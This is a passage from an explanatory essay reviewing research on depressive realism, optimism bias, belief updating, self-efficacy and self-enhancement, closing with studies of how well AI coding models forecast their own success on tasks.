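According to the same account, the research team attributes the advantage to non-depressed people's optimism bias. That bias could explain why such people overrate their own control, but it is a less obvious explanation for lie detection, since the speakers are strangers and the viewer gains nothing by believing them.

These conditions explain much of the difference between the three averages. Bujold and colleagues pooled only studies of the kind of task that most favours realism. Yeung and colleagues added many studies of other tasks, including judgments about other people, and their average moved away from realism.

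The severity of depression matters as well. Moore and Fresco found an effect of −0.16 in studies that measured depression with questionnaires, which often pick up ordinary low mood, and only −0.04 in those that used diagnostic interviews. (The first figure has no minus sign in their abstract, but this is probably a misprint, because they also write there that such studies are more likely to find realism.) Yeung and colleagues found distortion more likely in severe clinical depression. Bujold and colleagues report that severity made no difference, but they only compared studies that set the threshold for depression at 9 points on a 63-point scale with studies that set it at 10, which is too small a difference to test the effect of severity well.

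The pattern is a problem for the view that people need illusions to act. If seeing reality accurately made people inactive, the most severely depressed people should be the most accurate, but they are the most likely to distort reality. A defender could reply that losing illusions causes mild depression, and that poor sleep and concentration impair people's judgment as the illness gets worse. The argument could then still hold for mild low mood, but it could no longer explain severely depressed people's failure to act by saying that they judge too accurately.

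### What researchers were looking for

Some of the support for realism may reflect how psychologists chose and reported their studies. Among the studies Moore and Fresco analyzed, the effect was −0.03 in those with an objective standard of accuracy and −0.15 in those without one. A study without such a standard might compare a student's view of her own social skills with an observer's opinion. If the observer is harsh, a student with a low opinion of herself will look realistic.

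Yeung and colleagues also found distortion more often in studies that did not acknowledge depressive realism. Selective reporting could produce this pattern. Suppose ten teams give people the same test, and depression has no effect on accuracy. By chance, five teams find the depressed group slightly more accurate and publish this as evidence of depressive realism. The other five find it slightly less accurate and mention this in papers about something else. Someone who searched only for papers on depressive realism would find just the five studies that support it.

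A more innocent explanation is that researchers interested in depressive realism tend to use control tasks, while those who study how patients read faces have no reason to mention depressive realism. Clinical researchers may also have their own expectations, since they often look for impairments. Comparing the two kinds of paper on the same task would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of task.

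### Revising beliefs after news

People who overestimate their prospects should meet plenty of evidence that they are wrong. Their optimism could survive because they update their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad news. Earlier experiments had found this pattern in healthy people but not in depressed people, but all of those experiments came from one research group. *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* (Hobbs, Vozarova and colleagues, 2022) reports the first independent replication.

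Hobbs and colleagues recruited 56 people with very few depressive symptoms and 54 with many, and asked them to estimate their chances of 40 bad events and 40 good ones. Suppose a participant puts her lifetime chance of being burgled at 40%, then learns that the average for people like her is 30%. They count this as good news. After going through the other events, she estimates her chance again. If she now says 33%, she has moved 7 points towards the average. The next table gives the average movement in percentage points and, in brackets, the share of the gap that people closed.

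| Group | Bad events, good news | Bad events, bad news | Good events, good news | Good events, bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not depressed | 12.5 (52%) | 8.0 (36%) | 7.8 (58%) | 7.8 (30%) |
| Depressed | 10.5 (38%) | 11.3 (54%) | 8.8 (60%) | 10.3 (38%) |

The results for bad events confirm the earlier finding that non-depressed people revised their estimates more after good news than after bad news, while depressed people revised theirs about equally after either. For good events, non-depressed people revised their estimates by exactly the same amount after good and bad news, so their optimism seems to have disappeared. However, the study was too small to establish that the results differ between the two kinds of event.

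The results differ when updating is measured in percentages. Depressed people's first estimates for bad events were often far too high, so they had more to correct after good news, and they corrected a smaller share of it. That looks more like pessimism than neutrality. For good events, both groups corrected a larger share of their error after good news. Whether someone counts as an optimistic updater therefore depends on the event and the measure.

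At the start, the depressed group was more accurate about good events, but much less accurate about bad ones. Calculations from Hobbs and colleagues' figures show that non-depressed participants put their risk of bad events about 4 points above the averages and their chance of good events about 16 points above. For depressed participants, the figures were about 14 and 9.

But a person's own risk can differ from the average. The depressed participants were younger, less often employed and less likely to own their home, so some of them may have been right to expect more trouble than most people.

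### Can the method create optimism?

The psychologists Adam Harris, Ulrike Hahn, Punit Shah and their colleagues argue that statistical artefacts can make unbiased people look optimistic in this task. One problem, as in the case of John's heart attack risk, is that the experimenter compares the news with the participant's estimate of her own risk, not with the average risk she expected.

For example, Nadia thinks 30% of people get a certain illness. She has never smoked, so she halves the figure and puts her own risk at 15%. Suppose halving is correct. The table shows what happens if she hears one of four figures and halves that instead.

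| Average she hears | Her new estimate | What the news is for her | How the experimenter sorts it | Recorded movement towards the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | Good | Good | 10 |
| 20% | 10% | Good | Bad | −5 |
| 40% | 20% | Bad | Bad | 5 |
| 50% | 25% | Bad | Bad | 10 |

Nadia changes her estimate by 7.5 points on average, whether the news is good or bad. The experimenter records an average change of 10 points after "good" news and 3.3 after "bad" news, and concludes that she is an optimist.

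If Nadia had a family history of the illness and correctly put her risk at one and a half times the average, the same sorting would make her look pessimistic, because she would move 10 points after "good" news and 30 after "bad". Depressed people tend to estimate their own risks as higher than other people do, so the artefact could even produce the difference between the two groups.

Researchers can avoid this problem by also asking participants what they think the average is. In one experiment that did this for 80 unpleasant events, people still revised their beliefs less after bad news than after good news, and departed further from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence. So sorting errors probably don't explain the whole asymmetry.

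A real optimist should also favour good news about good events, so these provide another check. Hobbs and colleagues recount that one team of critics found that people instead revised their beliefs about good events more after bad news. Garrett and Sharot, who defend the original finding, objected that the critics had used very likely events, such as going to a favourite restaurant, and made-up averages that participants might not have believed. When Garrett and Sharot used real probabilities for the coming month, people favoured good news about both good and bad events. Another study found this pattern only for bad events.

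The critics then tested events that are neither good nor bad. In *Optimism where there is none* (2022), Burton, Harris and colleagues found asymmetric updating for these too, which would mean that the method itself produces the pattern. Garrett and Sharot repeated the test in 2023 and found no asymmetry. Their result removes one of the most striking demonstrations against the task, but it doesn't resolve the sorting problem, which is a matter of arithmetic. Shah, one of the critics, also co-authored Hobbs and colleagues' replication, so at least the replication's result doesn't depend on researchers committed to the original finding.

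### What depressed people fail to learn

According to *Losing the rose tinted glasses* (2014), one of the early studies, healthy people respond to good news roughly as Bayes' rule requires but pay too little attention to bad news. If depressed people were realists who had only lost this bias, they would pay more attention to bad news than healthy people do.

*Belief Updating Deficits in Depression*, a meta-analysis of 33 papers with 3,431 participants, found that people with more depressive symptoms revised their beliefs less after positive information (a small correlation of −0.11), but found no association for negative information. Results were fairly consistent across studies, and the usual checks gave no sign that unfavourable results had gone unpublished. If healthy people already use good news about as much as they should, people with more depressive symptoms lose accuracy by using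 it less.

Kube and colleagues describe one way this can happen. In what they call cognitive immunisation, depressed people may disregard information that conflicts with their negative expectations (Association for Psychological Science, *Depression May Cause Us to View Success as an Exception to the Rule*). A student who gets a good mark might decide that the questions were unusually easy and still expect to fail the next exam.

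The best test of realism compares people's forecasts with what later happens to them. Maffly-Kipp, Strunk, Zhou and Fournier made this comparison for real events in *Learning from experience*, which Dolan (2026) describes in *Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias*. They chose 372 adults with either very high or very low levels of depressive symptoms and surveyed them three times, a month apart. Each time, participants estimated the chance of 40 everyday events in the coming month, such as receiving a gift or getting a headache, and reported which of them had happened in the past month.

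Participants with few symptoms overestimated how often good things would happen. Those with many symptoms had fewer good experiences and expected even fewer than they had. Their predictions about bad events were also less accurate, counting both overestimates and underestimates.

The depressed participants were more likely than the others to raise their forecasts after something good happened, but by the third survey they had often lowered them again. Their revised forecasts for bad events lasted. This may help explain why the laboratory results are mixed, since most of those tasks measure a belief once, shortly after the news, and would miss a change that fades within a month. These findings rest on participants' own reports, though, including their memory of what had happened.

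Maffly-Kipp and colleagues left out people with middling symptoms, so they can't say whether those people are the accurate ones. This matters for the argument about agency because, if bias shifts gradually from optimism to pessimism as symptoms increase, the average person with no bias would be mildly depressed, much as Taylor and Brown's readers might expect. The study also reports group averages, so it can't show how many people with few symptoms made accurate forecasts and were perfectly well.

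A low opinion of oneself may also be inaccurate from the start. In *Biased belief priors versus biased belief updating*, participants judged how likely others were to choose them as a teammate. Those who scored higher on a measure of depression expected to be chosen less often. Their actual popularity didn't explain this, although a sample of 66 may be too small to detect a modest link. Across all participants, the correlation between expected and actual popularity was only 0.06.

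### Underconfidence

When people rate their own performance on a test, depression usually goes with lower confidence. This could make depressed people more accurate than others if the others were overconfident, but they aren't always. *Depression, Confidence, and Decision* compared clinically depressed patients with people of similar age on four tasks: recognising objects, answering general knowledge questions, making social judgments and comparing the lengths of lines. Afterwards, both groups underestimated how many answers they had got right, and the patients did so by slightly more, which made their estimates slightly less accurate.

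Some of these ratings are too low to be realistic. *Postdecision Evidence Integration and Depressive Symptoms*, reviewing earlier work, reports that depressed patients are about twice as likely as healthy people to rate their performance below chance. On a test with two possible answers to each question, someone who guesses throughout will get about half the questions right, so a patient who thinks she got 40% right believes she did worse than she would have by guessing.

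People can be less confident and still tell their good answers from their bad ones. *Depressive Symptoms are Associated with More Negative Global Metacognitive Biases in Combat Veterans* found that veterans with more depressive symptoms took a more negative view of their mental abilities over the previous month. But depressed veterans were no worse at recognising which of their answers on a task were correct, so they had kept their discrimination, as Omar did despite his inflated forecasts.

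It isn't clear whether low confidence helps to cause depression or follows from it. In one study, 162 volunteers used a phone app for eight weeks to record their moods and play a game in which they compared numbers of dots. Their confidence in their overall performance fell when their mood did, but neither change reliably came first. The link within each person was weak, with a correlation of −0.08.

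### Effort and reward

Even if depressed people did judge their chances better, that wouldn't show that accuracy made them inactive, because depression changes many other things. *Diminished reactivity effect of confidence rating on perceptual decision-making in depression* lists diminished motivation or a loss of pleasure, along with physical symptoms, among depression's defining features. Hedrih (2024), in *Depressed individuals take less joy in surprising good outcomes*, describes a study of students in Florida who learned their midterm grades. Depressed students felt less pleased than others when a grade was better than expected, but felt just as bad as others when it was worse.

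Enjoying rewards less and finding effort harder could be enough to keep someone at home. Suppose Leah and Tom agree, correctly, that there is a 60% chance that a party will be fun. Leah values a fun party at 10 and the effort of getting there at -4, so she expects to gain 2 and goes. Tom is depressed. He values a fun party at only 7 and the effort at -5, so he expects to lose 0.8 and stays in. Someone who knew only that Tom's forecast was accurate and that he stayed in might blame the forecast.

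Tom would go if he believed the chance of fun was above 71%, so an optimism bias could get him out of the house. He might also go without changing his forecast if a friend drove him there, or his therapist suggested trying one party a week for a month to see what happened. If he began to enjoy parties again, a 60% chance of fun would be enough for him to go.

Philosophers who defend useful illusions have mostly been careful about this subject. In *Costs and benefits of realism and optimism*, Bortolotti and Antrobus (2015) consider it too simple to describe a trade-off between truth and wellbeing. *In the Twisted Fairytale of Human Agency, Irrational Beliefs Are the Unlikely Heroes* (2025) accepts that depressive realism is controversial and may not replicate, but argues that the effect still counts against the view that rationality, agency and mental health always go together. The effect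 may well do so for mild low mood and judgments of personal control. For severe depression, the pooled results look closer to the view that the three go together, since the people who find it hardest to act are also more likely to misjudge things.

These studies can't supply a group of people who judge themselves accurately and aren't depressed. If accuracy itself holds people back, such people should give up sooner than optimists with the same ability, energy and enjoyment of success.

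## Whether optimism makes people persist and succeed

Psychologists have tested whether optimism makes people act by randomly raising some people's expectations and lowering others'. What they then measure matters, because optimism could get people to start a task without making them persist, or make them persist without improving their performance. It could also just make them happier.

### Persisting and performing

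Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, ran experiments of this kind with three tasks. In the first, 102 people online practised guessing the ages of strangers in five photographs. Tenney and colleagues then told each person that, judging by the practice, they would get either 70% or 30% of the answers right on the real test, but a computer had chosen the figure at random. The real test had ten photographs. A guess within three years of the true age counted as correct, and each correct answer gave the person a chance of winning $50.

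Another 203 people went through the same procedure with ten maths problems and had up to 90 seconds for each. In the third task, 310 people looked for Waldo, a cartoon character hidden in crowded drawings, and could give up on any of the twelve drawings whenever they liked. Their false feedback was that they would either do better than 75% of test-takers or end up in the bottom 25%.

For each task, separate observers learned what feedback the two groups had received and predicted how they would do.

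| Measure | High expectations | Low expectations | What observers predicted (high, low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages guessed correctly | 42.7% | 39.4% | 60.7%, 46.5% |
| Maths problems solved | 45.3% | 44.0% | 67.3%, 54.9% |
| Waldos found, out of 12 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 8.1, 6.1 |
| Minutes spent looking for Waldo | 15.0 | 12.4 | 18.7, 17.1 |

Expectations reliably affected only how long people spent looking for Waldo. The observers predicted the opposite, that the optimists would get much better results but search hardly any longer.

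The optimists gained little from the extra time. The people with low expectations found a Waldo about every 2.4 minutes. At that rate, the optimists should have found one more Waldo in their additional 2.6 minutes, but they found only 0.3 more. They probably spent much of that time on the drawings where Waldo was hardest to find.

These experiments were large enough to rule out benefits as big as the observers predicted, but not small ones. The maths results are compatible with the optimists solving anywhere from 5 percentage points fewer problems to 7 points more. When Tenney and colleagues repeated the maths test in person with students, the two groups scored 54.4% and 54.0%. In another repeat online, the people with low expectations did best, apparently because they were already better at maths. The tasks don't seem to have been chosen to disadvantage optimists, since Tenney, Logg and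 Moore write in an account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that they picked them because they expected optimism to help.

The participants' own forecasts make the age and maths results more useful for judging whether optimism is necessary. People who were told they would get 30% right expected an average of 44% on the age test and got 39%. On the maths test, they expected 47% and got 44%. The optimists overestimated themselves by 23 percentage points on both tests. The two groups did about equally well, even though the first group's forecasts were close to accurate on average and the optimists' were far too high. Many people in the first group may still have overestimated or underestimated themselves.

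The Waldo experiment, by contrast, had no group with accurate expectations. The optimists expected to beat 59% of test-takers, and the others expected to beat 44%. The average person beats about half, so the optimists somewhat overrated themselves and the others somewhat underrated themselves. The difference in persistence might therefore come as much from the harm of underrating oneself as from any benefit of overrating oneself. A third group with accurate expectations could have settled this. Even the pessimistic group searched for 83% as long as the optimists, for a flat fee of 75 cents.

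Tenney and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a similar split between persistence and performance. In 1990, Thérèse Bouffard-Bouchard gave 64 undergraduates false feedback about how they compared with their peers on a verbal task, replacing nonsense words in sentences with real ones. Students whose confidence had been raised by the feedback completed more problems but didn't get more of them right.

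More persistence should help where results depend mainly on the number of attempts. Suppose each job application has a 10% chance of producing an offer. Someone who sends 16 has an 81% chance of at least one offer, and someone who sends a quarter more (20) has an 88% chance. But a person who knows the 10% chance can work this out without being optimistic.

Failure may also make people persist. Tenney and colleagues cite research by Steven Heine and others in which early success motivated North American participants more than early failure did, while the reverse was true of Japanese participants. If failure can make people try harder, expecting success can't be the only source of persistence.

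### Whether confidence comes before success or after it

Much of the research on expectations and achievement concerns self-efficacy, a person's belief in their ability to do a particular task. The psychologist Albert Bandura made it central to his theory of motivation. People with more self-efficacy tend to perform better, but it is hard to tell whether the belief or the performance comes first.

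Researchers can follow the same people over time and see whether they do better after their confidence has risen. This controls for lasting differences in ability between people, but not for the effects of practice. A person learning to type gets faster and more confident every week, so speed and confidence will rise together even if confidence has no effect on speed.

In *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Within-Person Self-Efficacy Domain*, Sitzmann and Yeo (2013) pooled studies of this type and checked what remained after removing each person's steady trend.

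| Relationship within the same person | Correlation | Correlation without the steady trend |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence and later performance | 0.23 | 0.06 (could be chance) |
| Performance and later confidence | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The correction could be too severe. If confidence is part of why people steadily improve, removing the trend also removes some of confidence's real effect. However, the same correction left most of the link from performance to later confidence in place. Sitzmann and Yeo conclude that confidence is mainly a product of past performance. Under some conditions, they found that confidence correlated moderately with later performance (up to 0.33), but past performance always had the stronger effect.

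*Revisiting the Within-Person Self-Efficacy and Performance Relation* reports that students became more confident after doing well, but increases in confidence weren't followed by better performance. This was true both for exams in a course and for a computerised learning task.

Bandura and Edwin Locke rejected this criticism. In *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited* (2003), they cite nine meta-analyses as evidence that belief in one's abilities improves motivation and performance. But Beck and Schmidt point out in *Negative Relationships Between Self-Efficacy and Performance Can Be Adaptive* (2015) that the relationship can disappear or turn negative when researchers separate out the effect of past performance on confidence. A large number of positive correlations adds little support for Bandura and Locke's claim if most of them include that effect.

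### Starting a task and dividing up effort

Confidence can also reduce effort, as when a student who thinks he is brilliant studies less. In *Two studies examining the negative effect of self-efficacy on performance*, Vancouver, Thompson and colleagues (2002) raised the confidence of 43 of 87 undergraduates playing an analytic game, and those students did worse on the next trial. In a second study of 104 students, those with higher self-efficacy became overconfident about how well they had assessed earlier feedback, and so made more logic errors.

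Bandura objected to the methods of this research. He complained, for instance, that one of the earlier studies used a guessing game whose rounds were unrelated, and that the researchers had discarded participants who guessed the solution on the first trial. On an Ohio University web page, Vancouver replies to 20 alleged deficiencies in several papers, calling 15 false or mostly false and five true but trivial.

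A later experiment, described by Beck and Schmidt, suggests how confidence might both help and hurt. Vancouver, More and Yoder (2008) gave people three minutes to "nail" as many boards as they could by clicking on squares that moved around a screen. The boards came one at a time and varied in size. Before each board, players saw its size and decided how long to spend on it, from zero seconds (skipping it) to ten.

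Players were more likely to skip the smallest boards, which they had little confidence of hitting. But among the boards they attempted, they allowed more time for the smaller ones. Confidence therefore made people more willing to attempt a board, but it also led them to allow less time for it.

Small boards were harder to hit, so the players had good reason to change their confidence. The experiment shows how people use a reasonable forecast to divide up their time, but it doesn't show what happens when the forecast is too high. An invented example shows why such a forecast could cause trouble at both steps. Suppose one player knows how long each board will take, while another expects each to take a third less time than it does.

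| Board | Time it needs | Accurate player | Overconfident player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3 seconds | Allows 3, hits | Allows 2, misses |
| Medium | 6 seconds | Allows 6, hits | Allows 4, misses |
| Small | 12 seconds | Skips it | Allows 8, misses |
| Total | | 9 seconds, two hits | 14 seconds, no hits |

Real players would leave themselves some margin, so they wouldn't do this badly. Still, the overconfident player starts a board that nobody could hit in ten seconds and gives too little time to the two that were within reach. More optimism wouldn't fix either mistake, at least until the optimism was so extreme that it became obvious.

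In his summary of the research at Ohio University, Vancouver writes that spending less effort when one expects to do well is efficient, and may not hurt performance, if the expectations are well calibrated.

Beck and Schmidt studied the same trade-off in a maths test. People's tendency to spend less time when confident was strongest when time was short. Those who spent a moderate amount of time on each problem did best overall, because the first minute usually helps more than the fifth, which is better spent on the next problem. A student who is sure of an answer and moves on may lose a little on that question but gain more on the rest of the test.

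In an experiment comparing different people, Vancouver, Gullekson and colleagues (2014, *Finding a Between-Person Negative Effect of Self-Efficacy on Performance*) found that confidence lowered motivation and the quality of people's work. It also led people to take on more tasks, apparently because they put less into each one. That might be an improvement for someone sorting letters, but not for someone checking aircraft.

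### Feeling well

Laboratory tasks last minutes, but defenders of positive illusions usually have longer projects in mind. Richard Robins and Jennifer Beer (2001) followed 508 undergraduates, most of them through four years of college. According to Science News' *Self-illusions come back to bite students*, some expected much better college grades than their school grades and test scores justified. These students did no better academically than realistic or self-critical students and were no more likely to graduate. Their self-esteem and interest in their studies fell each year.

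The students weren't randomly assigned to be optimistic, so the study can't prove that optimism caused the decline. But the comparison quite favors the optimists, because some of them might have known something that their records didn't show, such as an illness that had lowered their school grades. Those students would have had a better chance of doing well than their records suggested, yet the optimists as a group did no better.

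In another study, Robins and Beer had 360 students work on a decision in teams of five and then rank everyone's contribution. About a third ranked themselves far higher than their teammates did, and only this group felt much happier after the task. Robins suggests that such people stay involved in something until their results threaten their view of themselves, and then lose interest. If so, illusions could make people more persistent at the start of a project and less persistent later. Shelley Taylor responded that the findings don't negate the evidence for moderate self-enhancement, especially as a source of motivation.

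Feeling better about oneself doesn't necessarily improve one's work, either. Forsyth, Lawrence and colleagues, in *Attempting to Improve the Academic Performance of Struggling College Students*, ran a randomised experiment with weak students in a psychology class. They predicted that encouraging the students to maintain their self-worth would raise their achievement, but the intervention backfired. This result bears only indirectly on optimism, because self-worth isn't a forecast.

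The best evidence in favour of illusions concerns happiness. In *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* (2019), Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues pooled studies of self-enhancement, the tendency to see oneself too favourably. They measured adjustment by good moods, life satisfaction, and few negative feelings or symptoms of depression. Across 237 studies with 117,141 people, those who self-enhanced more also reported being better adjusted, with a correlation of 0.18.

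Most of these studies never checked whether people's favourable views were wrong. They used questionnaires on narcissism, for example, or asked people to compare themselves with the average person. But in the 25 studies that compared people's views with test results or other people's ratings, the correlation was almost the same, at 0.20.

Replication Index objects that most research on the benefits of positive illusions relies on people's ratings of their own well-being. Someone who overrates her intelligence may also overrate her happiness. Dufner and colleagues partly answer this with data from 29 studies in which friends, relatives or professionals judged how well adjusted each participant was. The correlation between positive illusions and these judgments was 0.12, and it didn't shrink when they left out studies in which participants had chosen their own judges. That is small, accounting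 for 1% to 2% of the differences between people. Friends may partly be repeating what the person tells them, but the correlation doesn't seem to come merely from a habit of giving high ratings.

People who overrate themselves on qualities like competence and assertiveness tend to seem more capable and forceful to others, but also less warm.

### High opinions and inflated ones

A simple way to measure how much people overrate themselves is to subtract their real ability from their opinion of it. But this difference changes whenever either number changes, so a study can mistake the effect of one number for the effect of the gap. For example, if students' happiness depends only on how good they think they are, and their grades only on how good they really are, a study could wrongly attribute differences in both to the gap.

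| Student | Test score | Self-rating | Self-rating minus score | Happiness | Later grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 50 | 70 | +20 | 7 | 50 |
| Felix | 60 | 60 | 0 | 6 | 60 |

Clara overrates herself, is happier than Felix and gets worse grades, but overrating herself causes neither difference. If her real ability rose to 70 and her opinion of herself stayed the same, she would no longer overrate herself, yet she would be just as happy as before. Her grades would improve only because she had become a better student. A researcher who looked only at the difference score would wrongly conclude that overrating oneself makes people happy and harms their grades.

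Dufner and colleagues describe a similar problem in studies that measure self-enhancement by subtracting a friend's rating of someone from the person's own rating, and then ask friends how well adjusted the person is. A friend who admires the person will rate both her ability and her adjustment highly. The high ability rating makes her seem to overrate herself less, so people who seem to self-enhance less also seem better adjusted, and self-enhancement looks harmful even if it isn't. The correlation between self-enhancement and adjustment was −0.17 in the three studies that used this method, and Dufner and colleagues left them out of the average of 0.12.

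Statistically holding ability constant is better than subtracting it, but it still doesn't separate a high opinion of oneself from an inflated one. Among students who all scored 50, those with the highest opinion of themselves are also the ones who overrate themselves most. *Enhanced versus simply positive* (2018) proposes a stricter test, which estimates separate effects for the two numbers:

outcome = *a* + *b* × self-rating + *c* × test score

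If people are happier because they overrate themselves, *b* should be positive and *c* negative. Among students with equally high opinions of themselves, those with less ability should be happier, because their opinions are more inflated. In the example, *b* is 0.1 and *c* is zero, so only the opinion matters. The article concludes that many effects earlier researchers had credited to self-enhancement came from a positive self-view alone.

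The psychologist Klaus Fiedler argued that the method gives inaccurate results when there is a suppressor effect, which roughly means that one variable hides or exaggerates the influence of another. Humberg, Dufner and colleagues reply in *The true role that suppressor effects play in condition-based regression analysis* that this criticism is unwarranted.

Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2019), in *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?*, tested six competing hypotheses in five studies with 2,823 people. They compared people's opinions of their own reasoning and vocabulary with their test results, and used six measures of how well people were doing personally and socially. A high self-view, whether or not it was accurate, best predicted most of the outcomes. Overrating oneself had specific benefits or costs for a few outcomes. There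 was little support for the idea that accuracy is beneficial in itself, or for Baumeister's suggestion that a small illusion is best.

People with real ability can think highly of it and be right, so illusion isn't the only way to get whatever benefit a high opinion of oneself brings, but people with little ability have to be wrong to think highly of it. If a high self-view does make people happier, someone who accurately sees that she isn't very good at reasoning will miss out, unless thinking well of something else, like her cooking or her loyalty as a friend, helps her just as much. It is also possible that much of the influence runs the other way, and being happy makes people think better of themselves.

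### Knowing when to stop

Many people think that people should be realistic when making a decision and optimistic when carrying it out. Tenney and colleagues asked 80 people what someone with a known chance of success should believe her chances are. Participants recommended a belief close to the real figure if she had important decisions to make, but one about 8 percentage points too high if she needed motivation to work hard.

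However, a person in the middle of a long project is doing both at once, because every month she works on it, she is also deciding not to stop. Suppose an inventor has a 5% chance each year of selling her invention for $100,000, and each year's work costs her $10,000. On average, another year brings in $5,000, half of what it costs. If she believes her chance is 15%, she expects to gain $5,000 a year and carries on. She will probably sell the invention eventually if she can afford to wait, and people may well admire her for never giving up. But the sale takes 20 years on average, by which time she will have spent $200,000.

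Thomas Åstebro and colleagues studied inventors who persisted after being advised to stop. How much these inventors lost by persisting depends on how often the advice was right. Tenney and colleagues cite research on overly optimistic entrepreneurs who lost a great deal of money on failed businesses, and other research suggesting that giving up on an unreachable goal is good for well-being. If optimism makes people persist, they will persist with hopeless projects as well as promising ones, unless they have some other way to distinguish them.

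Even ordinary forecasts can be hard to get right. *Looking on the (B)right Side of Life* (Dawson, 2023) used annual surveys of 36,312 people in Britain, who said whether they expected to be better off, worse off or about the same in a year's time. Dawson compared their answers with the later change in their household income, after inflation, and treated any change of up to 5% as no change. About 35% of the forecasts were too optimistic, 34% were too pessimistic and 31% were right. If the forecasts had been unrelated to what happened, about 29% would have been right by chance.

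These figures suggest that people are only slightly biased towards optimism overall, and have very little ability to tell good years from bad ones. The measure may explain part of this, since people can feel better off for reasons that don't show up in household income, such as paying off a loan.

Dawson also looked at cognitive ability, using tests of memory, verbal fluency and reasoning. Among people with very low scores, 9.5% of forecasts were extremely optimistic, meaning that the person expected to be better off but ended up worse off. Among people with very high scores, the figure was 6.2%. The high scorers' forecasts were also 22% more likely to be right, but 53% more likely to be extremely pessimistic. These differences are estimated after adjusting for age, income, education and other characteristics. Without such adjustments, the correlation between ability and extreme optimism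 was only −0.015.

Dawson suggests that some of the harm people blame on optimism, such as rash financial decisions, may come from low cognitive ability. If an optimistic entrepreneur earns less than a cautious one, she may have overrated her chances, but she may also have been worse at judging a market or keeping accounts.

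## How well AI models predict their own success

Researchers can ask an AI model to estimate its chances on hundreds of tasks, have it try them all, and use automated tests to check which attempts worked. With a person, they can seldom compare a forecast with more than one attempt. Most studies of this kind have found that models overestimate their chances. This doesn't settle whether the models are optimistic, because the tasks were often hard and the models may not act on the estimates they state.

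### Forecasts before, during and after coding

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of programming problems from real software projects. The average solution changes 107 lines of code across four files. Newer models have since superseded all three.

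One copy of a model did the task, and another copy estimated the chance of success. The forecasting copy could read the project's code but couldn't run or change anything. It made some forecasts from the task description alone, some after seeing the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the other copy's steps, and some after seeing the finished patch (the proposed change to the code).

| Model | Tasks solved | Forecast before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | Forecast after |
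|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

When the models could see the finished patch, they overestimated their success by 38, 55 and 34 percentage points. Across all the methods, they predicted at least a 70% chance of success in 62% of the forecasts for failed tasks, but a chance below 30% in only 11% of the forecasts for successful tasks.

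The models' forecasts of success fell as they worked, which Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". The forecasts fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so a supervisor could not use the drop to decide which tasks to stop early. Claude's forecasts fell slightly more on its successes (46 points) than on its failures (38 points). By the 75% mark, Claude was underconfident by 10 points.

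The forecasts seem to depend more on what the forecasting copy sees than on a fixed optimism about its abilities. Fixed optimism shouldn't produce forecasts that go from 64% to 17% and back to 61% on the same tasks. Seeing half-finished work seems to lower the forecast, and seeing a finished patch seems to raise it because the patch usually looks plausible. In one case, a forecaster that had seen only the task gave it a 45% chance of success, because the solution depended on the exact name of a setting that it had no way to look up. The forecast made after seeing a sensible-looking patch was 82%, but the patch failed.

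The forecasts also did a poor job of separating successes from failures. Given one random success and one random failure, a forecaster that is guessing will give the success the higher number 50% of the time. Before the work, GPT did so 62% of the time, Claude 64% and Gemini 53%. After seeing the patch, the figures were 58%, 55% and 51%, so the extra information seems to have made the forecasts slightly worse, although 100 tasks are too few to be sure. GPT solves 35% of such tasks, and forecasting 35% every time would give a Brier score of 0.23, where lower is better. GPT's best score was 0.31, and the other two models also did worse than this simple rule.

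### Asking for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues got better forecasts by telling the forecasting copy to look for bugs in the patch before estimating its chance of success. Average forecasts fell to 61% for GPT, 62% for Gemini and 47% for Claude. On one task where the patch failed, a copy with the ordinary instructions treated the patch as a tidy one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. A copy told to look for bugs found that another part of the program would still omit the new information, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

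The bug search could have lowered every forecast by the same amount, which would improve only calibration, or lowered forecasts more for bad patches, which would also improve discrimination between good and bad patches.

| Model | Fall in forecast for successes | Fall in forecast for failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

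For Gemini and Claude, the bug search seems to have found real faults, though neither difference is statistically reliable. For GPT, it just lowered every forecast, which a statistical correction does better. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts a model's stated probabilities into observed success rates. This cut GPT's average calibration error to 1 percentage point, compared with 30 points for the bug search, which also cost about twice as much as an ordinary review.

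However, GPT's forecasts separated successes from failures so weakly that most of them must have been close to 35% after correction. Like Ines's forecasts of 50% for everything, they would help little in choosing which patches to trust. Correcting other agents' forecasts may be more useful. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that stated confidence exceeded the success rate, but describes that confidence as useful for ranking.

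### Learning from failure

Nothing in Kaddour and colleagues' study depended on the models' forecasts. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) also examined how models use their forecasts. The models it tested, from Meta's Llama family, OpenAI and Anthropic, are now out of date too.

The first experiment used 1,140 short programming tasks. Each model estimated its chance of solving a task before trying it, and every model was overconfident. Most models' estimates were still better than chance at separating the tasks they solved from the ones they failed. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident than the weaker ones, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

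In the second experiment, a model received nine contract offers, one after another. If it accepted a contract, it earned $1 for a correct program or lost $1 for an incorrect one, and then learned the result. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that each model could do half of them. A model that accepted every offer would therefore earn nothing on average, as would one that declined every offer. A model that accepted only the tasks it could do would average 50 cents per offer.

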